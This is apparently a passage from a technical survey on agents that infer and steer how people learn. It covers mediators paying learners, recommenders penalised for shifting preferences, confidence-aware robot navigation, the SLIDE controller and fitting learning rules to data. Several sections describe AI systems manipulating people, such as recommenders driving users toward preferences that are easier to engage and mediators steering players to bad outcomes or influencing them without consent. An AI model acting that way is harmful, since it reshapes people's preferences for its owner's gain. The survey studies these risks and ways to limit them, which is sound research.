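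The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from two candidates to 59,049 only triples it if ζ stays the same. Similar candidates take more steps to tell apart. If two rules predict normally distributed responses with the same spread, halving the distance between their averages roughly quadruples the number of steps.

Identifying the learning rule helps only if the agent has enough time left to use it. Huang and colleagues prove that an agent can get within a tolerance ε of the best final score if it meets two conditions. Its probability of identifying the wrong rule must be at most ε divided by twice the highest possible score, and it must then be able to steer the learner, from wherever the learner is, to within ε/2 of the best final score in the remaining steps. If the highest score is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the agent can pick the wrong rule up to 5% of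 the time.

### Exploring first and then steering

Huang and colleagues propose First-Explore-Then-Exploit for sets of candidate rules too large for belief-based planning. The agent practises on simulated learners to find the payments that best reveal the true rule. It uses those payments on the real learners for a fixed number of steps, picks the maximum-likelihood rule, and plans the remaining steps as if that rule were certain. The agent practises only in simulation because it gets one run with the real learners and cannot reset them.

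The test of the method used ten simulated agents who each choose between actions A and B. The mediator benefits only when all ten choose A, but the agents have no reason of their own to prefer it, so the mediator has to pay them. Each agent begins by choosing A a third of the time. The mediator has 500 steps and can pay up to 1 for an action.

Some of the agents are "avaricious", which here means that they learn more slowly when the mediator pays them well, and so can collect payments for longer. At each step, the simulator draws an agent's learning rate from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of

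1.5 − β × max(0, V − λ)

where V is the agent's expected payment, λ is the payment at which it starts to slow down, and β sets how sharply it does so. The threshold λ is 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, and an agent with an infinite threshold never slows down. With three types for each of ten agents, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The mediator does not need a probability for every one. The types are independent, so it can keep three probabilities for each agent.

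An agent whose threshold is 0.75 behaves exactly like an ordinary agent as long as its expected payment stays below 0.75, so a mediator that offers only weak incentives can't identify the agent's type, however many steps it watches. Random payments between 0 and 1 help little. At the start, they lift an agent's expected payment above 0.75 in only about 14% of steps, by 0.08 on average. With a β of 1, the value Huang and colleagues used early in the process, the agent's mean learning rate in those steps falls from 1.5 to about 1.42, which is small compared with the random variation of 0.5. Paying the maximum for both actions would lower it to 1.25 at every step.

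The mediator identified the types with nearly 100% accuracy after 30 steps when it chose its payments strategically, but needed more than 300 when it chose them at random. The types matter for steering because large payments speed up ordinary agents but can slow avaricious ones almost to a stop.

Huang and colleagues then compared three mediators: one that knew the types from the start, and two that first explored for 30 steps, one strategically and the other at random. The strategic explorer came close to the fully informed mediator on both cost and final result, while the random explorer finished much further from the target. The comparison covered three of the 59,049 combinations: all ten agents with a threshold of 0.75, all ten ordinary, and five of each. None included agents with a threshold of 0.25.

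As in the experiment with two learning rates, the mediator sees a sample of every agent's learning rate at each step. A mediator that saw only behaviour would learn nothing about these rates by paying the maximum for both actions, because equal payments give an agent no reason to change its choices. It would have to pay more for one action than the other and infer the learning rate from how far the choices moved.

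### Fitting a rule without a list of candidates

*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that works out how players learn without a list of candidate rules. The planner makes small random payments, records how the players' choices change, and fits a polynomial that predicts the change from the current choices and payments. It has only a handful of observations, normally far too few for this, so it considers only polynomials that keep the predicted probabilities valid and shift players towards actions that pay them more, given what the others are doing.

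The planner then steers the players by model predictive control. At each step it uses the fitted rule to plan a short way ahead, makes only the first payment in the plan, observes the players again and replans. The fitted rule only has to be accurate over a short horizon because the planner replans at every step. With 11 observations, the method could therefore steer a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' behaviour is too chaotic for any fitted rule to predict for long.

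In a Stag Hunt game, the method needed only four observations to bring the players' final probability of hunting within about 0.0002 of the target, on average over 100 starting points, at a cost of 50. Two standard methods for fitting unknown dynamics ended 0.66 and 0.78 from the target, with costs above 1,000. However, the true rule in this game was itself a polynomial, so the method could recover it almost exactly. In a game of matching pennies, where the true rule was not a polynomial, the method's average final error was about 0.10, compared with about 0.20 and 0.28 for the other two.

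Neither approach is safe for every kind of learner. Canyakmaz and colleagues don't assume that the true rule is on a list, but they do require players to move towards better-paid actions, which excludes someone who resists being paid. Their small random payments keep the cost of probing down but are too small to reveal avaricious agents. Huang and colleagues adapted this method to their ten-agent game as their random explorer. They acknowledge that a like-for-like comparison is difficult, since the games Canyakmaz and colleagues used don't pose much of an exploration problem.

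Economists and control engineers have long studied a related problem, in which the planner knows roughly how people respond but not what they want. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) presents a method that estimates people's preferences while choosing incentives. Its regret relative to a planner that knows the preferences grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that its estimates of preferences converge to the true values even if the planner does not keep varying the incentives just to gather data.

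A planner can sometimes influence agents without identifying their learning rule. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the agents follow an unknown learning process, and the planner adjusts the incentives gradually while they adapt. The paper proves that the agents' behaviour ends up tracking the equilibrium for the current incentives, provided the learning process would settle down if the incentives stopped changing. The method suits a planner who can wait, because the proof covers the agents' eventual behaviour but not their behaviour before then.

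### Steering large populations

With thousands of people, an agent cannot track a separate belief about each one. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* studies mean-field games, where the population is so large that each member responds to its overall behaviour rather than to particular individuals. The mediator relies on the no-regret assumption, which here must hold over every stretch of rounds, instead of trying to identify a learning rule. It does have to learn the game itself, including how actions move members from one state to another and what rewards they already receive.

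The mediator explores optimistically. It keeps a set of all the models of the game that are consistent with its data, picks the combination of model and target behaviour with the best predicted result, and pays the population to adopt that behaviour. If the result is as good as predicted, the mediator has lost nothing. If it is worse, the model was wrong, and the mediator removes it from the set.

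The mediator can set the payments from observed behaviour alone, without a correct model. In each state, it compares the population's choices with the target choices and rewards members for closing the gap. It changes its target only when the number of observations of some action in some state has doubled, because each change could undo much of the progress of members who are still adapting to the previous target. The number of changes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

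If members learn by a standard gradient method, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the mediator needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve the average shortfall. If they always respond perfectly to the payments, it grows as T^(1/2), so four times as many rounds are enough. The average payment also shrinks towards zero when members have no other rewards. If they have other rewards, the mediator has to estimate those rewards and keep paying to offset them, or the population will drift back.

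This method combines exploring and steering, whereas Huang and colleagues' mediator stops exploring after 30 steps. But this method learns only about the game, so if the members break the assumption about regret, more data will not reveal it.

### Probing someone who is still learning

A probe changes the learner as well as measuring her. The tutoring program could get its 0.80 bits at once by marking a correct answer wrong. But if the pupil follows win-stay-lose-shift, the false failure makes her abandon her best method. If she is a Bayesian learner who began with no opinion, it lowers her estimate of the method's success rate from 0.82 to 0.75, and the false result stays in her record. Waiting for a real failure avoids this but takes time, because a method that works 80% of the time fails once in five attempts on average.

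Valentin and colleagues also warn that participants can sometimes tell when an experiment adapts to their choices, and that this may change how they behave. The agent would then identify the rule that people follow when they know they are being tested.

In a short interaction, there may be little to gain from identifying the rule. In the assistive bandit, a robot that knew each learner's rule from the start and used the policy trained for it would score only 0.83 points more over 50 rounds than the best single robot. If each probe uses a round on an option worth 0.4 less than the learner's own choice, two probes cancel almost all of that gain. Huang and colleagues' mediator could explore for 30 steps because it had 470 left in which to use the result.

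Some learners change rule partway through. Suppose the pupil is epsilon-greedy at first and repeats her choice after each of ten failures in a row. Even allowing for 5% slips, the evidence then favors epsilon-greedy over win-stay-lose-shift by more than a trillion to one. If she now switches to win-stay-lose-shift, the program needs 12 more failures before the evidence favors the new rule, and it plans with the wrong rule until then.

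The designer can fix this by assuming a small chance, say 2%, that the learner changes to the other rule before each response. The program then never becomes almost certain, and after only two switches it puts 79% on win-stay-lose-shift. The drawback is that an occasional slip by a learner who hasn't changed also moves the probabilities more. Valentin and colleagues' model with hidden exploring and exploiting states instead treats the changes as part of a single rule. A mediator that explores first and then commits has no protection, because it stops updating its choice of rule when the exploration ends.

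### Confident selection when every candidate is wrong

The mediator that met players with a learning rate of 0.5 gave almost all its probability to a rule that nobody followed. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied this problem after biologists noticed that Bayesian methods often give nearly 100% probability to evolutionary trees that conflict with one another. In their simplest example, a fair coin is tossed, and two candidate models give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Both are equally wrong, so no amount of data should favour either one. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the probability of the first model lies between 1% and 99% in only 27% of cases. In the rest, the method gives almost all the probability to one model, and it is equally likely to be either. After a million tosses, fewer than 1% of cases are still in that range.

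*On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) states that, with enough data, the probability concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth, even if it is only slightly closer. This can take a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu changed the candidates to 0.42 and 0.6, the worse one still received more than 99% of the probability after 1,000 tosses in about 15% of cases. They describe the method as becoming "overconfident before it becomes reliable". This happens when the candidates err in opposite directions. With candidates of 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the better one wins easily.

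*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents a similar pattern in real data, with cases from macroeconomics and neuroscience where nearly all the probability goes to one model although other measures of fit show little difference between the models.

The problem is worse with the pupil than with the coin, because her responses carry more evidence. Suppose she abandons a failed method half the time, which fits neither candidate rule. After ten failures, the program assigns more than 99% probability to one of the two rules in 55% of cases. It favors epsilon-greedy in 38% of all cases and win-stay-lose-shift in 17%.

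Valentin and colleagues caution that misspecification may do more damage when each probe depends on the responses to earlier ones. This is likely because an adaptive agent concentrates on situations where its candidate models disagree, so it gathers little evidence about whether they are all wrong.

To catch this, the agent can check its chosen rule against responses it didn't use to choose it. Suppose the program has settled on epsilon-greedy, which predicts that the pupil will abandon a strong method after 7.5% of failures. It watches the next ten failures and rejects the rule if she switches three or more times. The program would wrongly reject the rule for an epsilon-greedy pupil only about 3% of the time, and would correctly reject it about 95% of the time for a pupil who switches after half of her failures. The same threshold works for win-stay-lose-shift if the program counts stays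 instead of switches.

If the chosen rule fails, the designer needs to add candidate rules rather than let the agent switch to the runner-up, which explained the earlier responses even less well. Until the designer adds them, the agent has to plan without a rule it can trust.

The test should use the same conditions as the plan. A mediator that checks its rule with small payments and then steers with large ones has not tested for avaricious agents, and a program that checks only successes could not tell the pupil's two candidate learning rules apart. The test also takes time, since a pupil whose favourite method works 80% of the time needs about 50 attempts to produce ten real failures.

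## Planning cautiously when no learning rule can be trusted

An agent whose chosen learning rule has failed its check still has to act while the designer looks for a better one. Conservative planning limits the agent's influence so that the result is acceptable even if the assumed rule is wrong. The agent usually gives up some help that would have worked.

### Doing less

The simplest cautious rule is to fall back on no help unless the predicted gain is large. The robot in the assistive bandit always has such a fallback, since copying the person can never leave her worse off. The agent that valued a steering plan at 8 and a safe plan at 5 predicted a gain of 3 from steering but lost 2. If it had required a gain of more than 3, it would have taken the safe plan. But the same margin would stop it from steering a person who really does adapt 70% of the time, and so miss a true gain of 2. A designer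 can set the margin from the log by measuring how far past steering plans fell short of their predictions.

A cap on rewards limits the agent's loss even when its predictions are useless. If the tutor may give a pupil at most four rewards, at 0.05 each, it loses at most 0.20, however she learns. Without the cap, a tutor that kept expecting the next few rewards to be enough would give 114 of them to a pupil with a learning rate of 0.02, for a total of 5.70, to achieve a success worth 1. But a pupil with a rate of 0.4 needs five rewards, so the capped tutor would stop one reward too early and miss a net gain of 0.75.

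A cap limits the number of actions the agent takes, regardless of their effects. Bob, the man in the conspiracy-theory example, needed only one exposure to change his mind. To limit the effect on a person, a designer has to estimate how much the person changes and penalize the agent for that change.

### Putting a price on changed preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this for the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees. A recommender that plans many steps ahead to maximise engagement has an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. To discourage this, the researchers score every item a user picks in three ways: by her preferences at that moment, by the preferences she started with, and by the preferences she would have developed with a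 recommender that chose at random. The recommender maximises the sum, over all steps, of

r(current) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(random)

where r is the engagement that the item would produce under each set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights.

Bob's case shows what the middle term does. The ratings he gives at the time favour exposing him, but by his initial preferences every exposure scores −100. With a weight of 1 on that score, the total is −200 whether he is exposed three times or thirty, so the best plan is not to expose him.

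No one can observe the preferences a user would have had under a different recommender, so Carroll and colleagues estimate them. They train a neural network to predict how each user's preferences will change next, using records of what users saw and chose. The designer can then simulate users with a new recommender before releasing it. The method estimates from data how preferences change, but it assumes the choice rule is known.

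The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences were represented as directions on a circle. Users with preferences near either of two directions were more predictable and therefore easier to engage. The table below gives total engagement by each measure. A "short-sighted" recommender maximises only its score for the current step.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random choice | Total |
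|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-term planning drove users towards a single spot on the circle, where their initial selves would have found the recommended items worthless. The penalty prevented this, and engagement fell by about 30%. The last column is the quantity that the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise, so a high total there shows that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

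Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on the learned model of users, as a real designer would have to. For the long-term recommender without a penalty, the model estimated a total of 7.17, but the total with the "true" simulated users was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. Planning without a penalty had probably moved users into states that the model predicted badly, which is a common way for planners to overestimate their influence. The penalty kept users close to familiar behaviour, which also kept the model accurate.

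The method's weak point is its choice of baseline. Carroll and colleagues call the changes under random recommendations "natural", as an approximation to having no recommender. Yet in their simulation random recommendations also moved users, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the method penalises some harmless ones.

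### Losing confidence when a person does something unlikely

A fixed penalty or cap restrains the agent equally whether its model is working well or badly. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the degree of caution depend on how well the model has recently predicted the person. Their robot is a small quadcopter that has to cross a room where someone is walking. It predicts her steps with the noisily optimal choice rule and one extra number, β:

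P(u | x; β) = exp(β Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′))

As before, Q is how good action u looks in situation x, and the sum runs over all the actions u′ open to her. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure confidence in the model. When β is large, the robot expects her to take the action the model rates highest. When β is 0, it treats every action as equally likely.

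The robot holds a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after each action.

Suppose a woman is walking towards a door and can step ahead, left or right. Stepping ahead has a Q of 0, and the other two steps have a Q of −1. The robot considers only two values of β, 3 and 0, and starts with probabilities of 90% and 10%. If β is 3, she steps ahead 91% of the time and left 4.5% of the time. If β is 0, she takes each step a third of the time. She steps left, perhaps to avoid a spill that the robot can't see. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of a left step gives 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.041 and 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.033, so the probability that β is 3 drops from 90% to 55%. A second step to the left lowers it to 14%.

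Suppose the robot plans to fly through a spot that she would reach only by taking three steps to the left in a row. It rejects any point with a collision probability above 1%. At the start it puts that probability at 0.4% and flies through. After her first step to the left, it puts the probability of three more left steps at 1.7% and keeps clear. If she then steps straight ahead, its confidence in the high value recovers to 77%. The robot also slowly moves its probabilities back towards equal weights, so that old behaviour counts for less.

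To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared an adaptive robot, which adjusted β as it watched, with two robots whose β stayed fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, stayed farther away than either of the others, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal the robot did not know about, all three kept similar distances, and the adaptive robot reached its own goal several seconds sooner.

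The people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that they wouldn't. But the formula can also restrain an agent that wants to influence someone. As β approaches 0, the predicted responses become the same whatever the agent does to the person's internal state, so steering has no predicted benefit and a planner that penalizes steering will stop. Because β never falls below 0, the formula can represent someone who behaves at random, but not someone who reliably does the opposite of what the model expects.

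A low β can also result from either an erratic person or a bad model. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) describes a related problem in programs that estimate a person's body position from images, whose uncertainty estimates don't separate noisy observations from the model's own ignorance. The cause hardly matters when the robot only has to keep its distance. A designer deciding whether to collect more data needs to know it, since data can improve a bad model but won't make an erratic person predictable.

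Some recent work tries to detect this ignorance by comparing several models. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, predict pedestrians' paths with several neural networks and use the uncertainty in the predictions to constrain the robot's path. They tested the planner on recorded pedestrians, including some in a narrow corridor who moved unlike those in the training data. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) keeps the Bayesian approach and runs it on a graphics processor, so that a fast-moving robot can update its predictions in real time.

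Wider predictions leave the robot less room. Fisac and colleagues note that a robot that avoided every place a person might conceivably go could hardly work near people, so its operators have to choose an acceptable collision probability. They use 1%, but the risk over a whole path can be higher, because the planner approximates it by the risk at the path's most dangerous moment. The planner relies on frequent replanning to correct for this.

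### Influencing people only when there is a safe way out

A robot can keep influencing people and still prepare for unexpected responses. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, a robot arm does this with a controller called SLIDE. The arm and a simulated person share a table that holds two mugs and two bottles, and the person prefers the type of object that the robot isn't reaching for.

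The planning problem is a game between the robot, which tries to reach an object without a collision, and a simulated opponent, which controls the human arm and tries to make the robot fail. Each state x of the game has a value:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over robot actions of [max over human actions of V(x′)] } }

Here g is positive when the arms collide, l is zero or negative when the robot has reached an object, and x′ is the next state. If V(x) is zero or negative, the robot can reach an object without the arms colliding, whatever the opponent does.

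How cautious the robot is depends on what the opponent may do. If the opponent can make any movement the arm is capable of, the robot hangs back until the person is out of the way. SLIDE instead uses a model that predicts several courses the human arm might take over the next second, given the robot's own plan. For each course with a high enough predicted probability, the opponent may make any movement between the extremes of the likely ones. These limits covered about 40% of the arm's full range on average, compared with just over 60% for a model that ignored the robot's plan. Around the times when the person changed her mind, SLIDE's limits also widened to over 60%, so the robot was most careful when its influence was taking effect. The state of the game includes the current predictions, so the robot can plan for how its uncertainty will change.

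The researchers ran each controller for 1,000 simulated trials.

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 |
| Standard safety filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 |
| Game, opponent may do anything | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 |
| Game, limits ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 |
| SLIDE, person never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 |
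| SLIDE, person goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 |

SLIDE was 0.7 seconds faster than the controller that allows for any movement. It had five more collisions in 1,000 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. Collisions doubled with the person who always went for the robot's object, which is much less likely to be chance. Her responses often fell outside the limits SLIDE sets for the opponent. The researchers did not report how the more cautious controllers did with her, so it is unclear how much SLIDE's narrower limits contributed to the collisions. They suggest switching to the most cautious controller when predictions become unreliable, which would combine SLIDE with something like confidence-aware prediction.

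Even the controller that allowed for any movement collided 14 times. In theory, it should never collide if it starts from a position with a safe way to reach an object. But neural networks learned an approximate solution to the game, and the researchers recommend verifying such solutions for stronger assurances. The tests used simple simulated arms with two joints each and involved no real people.

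The people in these trials changed their goal within seconds and learned nothing that lasted. Applying the same design to a learner would mean letting the opponent choose the learner's next internal state from a bounded set, such as every state the learner could reach at a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.6. The harder part is giving the agent an action that reliably undoes its influence.

### Payments for any learner without regret

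An agent can avoid modelling how people learn if they learn well enough. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that players have no regret, which here has a precise meaning. In round t, let v_t(x) be what a player would have received for action x, including any payments, given what everyone else did. Her regret after T rounds is

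max over x of Σ v_t(x) − Σ v_t(x_t)

where x_t is the action she actually took. This is how much more she would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout. She is a no-regret learner if her regret divided by T shrinks to zero.

The mediator wants the players to reach a chosen equilibrium, a set of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a game where each player moves once per round, it promises a small bonus α to a player who takes her target action when all the others do so too. If someone else deviates, she gets the bonus plus a payment large enough to make up for the deviation. In the Stag Hunt game from the earlier payment experiment, hunting alone earns 0 and gathering earns at least 2. With a promise of 5 for hunting alone, hunting pays more than gathering whatever the other player does. The mediator makes the large payment only while somebody deviates.

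This is why the average payment can shrink. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, two players each have a total regret of at most √T, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. With a bonus of 0.1, each round off target adds at least 0.1 to a player's regret, so she can be off target in at most 100/0.1 = 1,000 rounds, or 10% of them. The mediator pays the other player an average of at most 0.1 per round in bonuses and 0.1 in insurance. If the game lasts a million rounds, a bonus of 0.032 lowers the limit on the average payment from 0.2 to about 0.06 per round, although the limit on the total rises from 2,000 to about 63,000.

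A fixed total budget can't work in general. Zhang and colleagues construct players who leave the wrong equilibrium only when the mediator makes leaving worthwhile. These players collect payments until the money runs out and then stay in the wrong equilibrium, all with very little regret. When a game has several stages and the mediator sees only what players did, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game, for any cap on each payment there is also a game in which steering fails.

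Their mediator must know the players' payoffs and a bound on their regret. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows how to learn the payoffs of any no-regret learners by paying them and sending them signals. Yorulmaz and Başar's mediator learns and steers at the same time, but they make a stronger assumption about the learner. It labels each round with a context, and each player must learn separately in each context, resuming where she left off when that context returns. A person would probably carry lessons over from one context to another.

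A more basic objection is that people give too much weight to recent experience to qualify as no-regret learners. Suppose one option pays 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 otherwise, and another always pays 0.5. A woman sees what both options pay every round and uses the error-correction rule with a learning rate of 0.5. Her estimate of the first option is above 0.5 after any round in which it pays 1 and below 0.5 after any round in which it pays 0. She therefore chooses the worse option in 30% of rounds and loses 0.2 on average each time. Her regret grows by an average of 0.06 per round for as long as she plays, reaching about 600 after 10,000 rounds.

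Milder biases toward recent outcomes do less harm. *Learning in Random Utility Models Via Online Decision Problems* (2025) cites substantial evidence that people respond more strongly to recent outcomes, and proves that one form of this bias is compatible with no regret. In the proof, the learner remembers her whole history and adds the average payoff of the last few rounds. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) warns that stronger biases, which grow as the game goes on, could break the no-regret property. The woman with the learning rate of 0.5 fails because old payoffs fade almost completely from her estimate.

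*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) measured the regret of bidders in a long series of auctions. Their regret fell over time in every version of the experiment, as the assumption predicts, but it levelled off and still amounted to a loss of 10–20% over the last 750 auctions. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) accordingly assumes only that players tend to minimise regret, and calls even this assumption far from trivial.

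The guarantee is much weaker when regret levels off. If a player's regret settles at 0.1 per round, she could be off target in every round despite a bonus of 0.1. A bonus of 0.32 minimizes the sum of the two payments, but even then the mediator can only be sure that she is on target in about two thirds of rounds, and may pay up to 0.63 per round. These are worst cases. When payoffs aren't random, the target action pays more in every round, so even someone who looks only at the last round would choose it. Paying people is least certain to work when luck plays a large part in what they earn.

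### Who bears the cost of a mistake

The party that gains from influence is often not the one harmed when it goes wrong. SLIDE's extra speed benefits whoever wants the robot's task done, while the person at the table bears the risk of a collision. A recommender's owner gains from engagement, while the user is left with changed preferences. A planner that maximises only the owner's reward will accept risks that the person being influenced would refuse.

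The designer can correct for this by counting her losses as the agent's own. If a mistake harms her 20 times as much as a success helps her, the agent should steer only when the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. An agent without a trustworthy learning rule can't calculate that chance, so it would need 62 attempts without a mistake to be 95% confident that the chance is that low. The people in those attempts would bear the risk.

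Mistakes matter less when the agent can undo them, but how easily it can do so depends on the learner. After the tutor's rewards end, four unrewarded attempts bring the fast pupil's estimate of the new method from 0.94 to below 0.1. The slow pupil, after 22 rewards, would need 21. The effects of a mistake therefore last longest in the learner who needs the most rewards to change. Bob's case is harder because once he has changed, he no longer wants the change undone, and his ratings would never reveal the error.

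Consent lets the person decide which risks to take. The agent has to ask before the influence starts, because afterwards it would be asking someone whose preferences it has helped to shape. Consent should also cover the outcome the agent is aiming for, because the same method can steer people to a bad outcome. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a mediator that wants the players to do as badly as possible to show why a mediator sometimes needs to recommend actions as well as pay for them. Once it can give recommendations, their method steers players to that bad equilibrium as reliably as to a good one. Asking for consent makes the planner's task harder, because some people resist influence they know about, but people are unlikely to consent to a plan that works only if they are unaware of it.

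Other road users and passers-by usually have no chance to agree to being influenced. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person expects the robot to avoid her, so they make the robot entirely responsible for keeping a safe distance. An agent should not try to influence someone at all when the harm could be lasting, the person has not agreed, and no learning rule has passed its check.

A designer who applied that standard to everything would withhold a lot of useful help. The copying robot leaves the win-stay-lose-shift learner with about twice the regret she would have with the right robot. The penalty that protects Bob from conspiracy theories would also keep him from music he dislikes at first and later loves, because both score the same under his initial preferences. In later work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should aim for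 and find that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

Caution can also fail to prevent the harm it is meant to avoid. In the SLIDE trials, the robot with the standard safety filter ended up without an object almost half the time and still collided in 19% of trials, because the researchers had tuned the filter by hand and it sometimes required movements beyond the arm's power. Even if an agent holds back, other people, programs and chance will keep changing the person.

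How cautious an agent should be depends on how large the possible loss is and whether the agent can reverse it. A strict worst-case planner refuses even to give a pupil one reward and measure the result. That refusal makes sense when an exposure could permanently change a person's beliefs. But when a pupil has asked to be taught, refusing to try one reward only deprives her of the lesson.

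## Fitting the learning rule to data

Caution limits the damage from a wrong learning rule but doesn't correct the rule. A designer who has records of people learning can try to fit the rule to them. She picks a flexible formula for how a learner's internal state changes and adjusts it until it predicts what the people in the records did. This is difficult because the records contain only actions, so she has to infer both what each person believed at each moment and the rule by which those beliefs changed.

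### From actions back to a rule

Suppose a tutor rewards a pupil three times for using the new method and, after each reward, lets her choose freely between the old and new methods without feedback. As before, her estimate of the new method starts at 0, she values the old method at 0.5, and she chooses each with probability proportional to exp(10q), where q is the value she gives it. She picks the old method after the first reward and the new one after the second and third. The probability of these choices is 0.4% if her learning rate is 0.1, 38% if it is 0.3, 55% if it is 0.4 and 45% if it is 0.5. The best-fitting rate is therefore about 0.4, and finding it doesn't require measuring her estimate directly.

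Tian and colleagues do the same with a neural network in place of the single number. They search for the network weights φ and the starting state θ(0) that maximise

Σ log P(u(t) | x(t); θ(t)), where θ(t+1) = f_φ(θ(0), everything seen and done so far)

The sum runs over every moment of every recorded demonstration, and P is the noisily optimal choice rule.

The pupil's case is easy because she only compares two numbers. Someone guiding a robot arm plans a whole path, so P depends on the long-run value of every possible command, and those values change whenever θ does. An exact solution would require solving a new planning problem at each moment of each demonstration, for every set of weights the search tries. The search also has to calculate how a small change in θ would alter the person's plan, to determine which way to adjust the weights.

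### The approximation that makes it solvable

Tian and colleagues simplify the person's planning problem to one with a known solution. They assume that she expects the next position to be Ax + Bu, a linear function of the position x and command u, and that her costs are quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The best command in this linear-quadratic problem is −Kx, where the matrix K is computed from A, B, Q and R using the Riccati equation. The internal state θ can be any part of this description, such as her estimate of B, her goal or her cost weights.

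Suppose the arm moves in one dimension, by b for each unit of command, and the operator tries to minimize the squared distance to the target plus the squared command, summed over all steps. If she believes b is 1, her best command is 0.62 times the remaining distance. If she has learned b is only 0.5, her best command is 0.78 times that distance. A command of 0.70 from a distance of 1 suggests that her estimate of b is about 0.73.

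The choice rule also simplifies to a normal distribution of commands around the best one, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in this example. From a distance of 1, the two beliefs predict average commands only 0.16 apart, so a single command is weak evidence. From a distance of 10, the averages are 1.6 apart, and a single command is much stronger evidence.

The researchers use a transformer for the learning rule. Transformers are the kind of network behind language models, and they are good at finding patterns in long sequences. At each step, the network takes in the position, the command and the resulting position, and outputs the person's next internal state, which is two to four numbers in these experiments. The network is not restricted to error correction, Bayes' rule or any other formula.

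The robot then plans with the fitted rule as described earlier. Because the fitted rule is too complicated for exact planning, the robot practises on a simulated person who follows it and improves its policy by trial and error. A teaching robot's reward at each step is

−‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* is the truth about the arm, u_H is the person's command and u is the movement the arm makes. The first term penalises the person's misunderstanding, and the second penalises the robot for overriding her.

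### Three kinds of simulated learner

With simulated people, Tian and colleagues could compare the fitted rule with the true one. They fitted it to 50 demonstrations per task, with random robot actions in each, and used three learners:

- A gradient learner shifts her estimate in the direction that makes the latest movement more probable.
- A threshold learner does the same but ignores evidence that calls for only a small change.
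- A Bayesian learner updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The first two learned about physics, either how strongly an engine tilts a lunar lander or how a robot arm with a faulty motor lags. As the fitted network got better at predicting their commands, its estimates of their hidden states also became more accurate, which wasn't guaranteed because a network could predict commands well with the wrong hidden states. A robot that planned with the fitted rule taught about as well as one given the true rule, and both corrected the person's misunderstanding much faster than random pushes or no help.

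The robot usually stopped teaching once the person understood the machine. The exception was the threshold learner with the robot arm, who stopped learning once her remaining error was too small for her to notice, so the robot had to keep working to maintain its reward.

The researchers also tested the gradient and Bayesian learners on tasks where the robot had no teaching goal and aimed only to get the job done with little intervention. One was the three-tray task. In another, the person wanted to move the gripper straight to a cup, but the robot knew that grasps succeed more often from above. As with the trays, the researchers say that the robot that ignored learning "gives up".

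Suppose that in each round, correcting a person gives the robot a penalty of 3 for disagreeing with her and a gain of 2 on the task. A robot that treats her as fixed expects to lose 1 each round it corrects her, so it does better to follow her commands. If the robot predicts that she will change her goal after four rounds of correction, it expects to lose 4 over those rounds and then gain 2 in every later round, so correcting her yields a net gain after the sixth round. The robot that ignores learning therefore underestimates its influence.

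### The study with a robot arm

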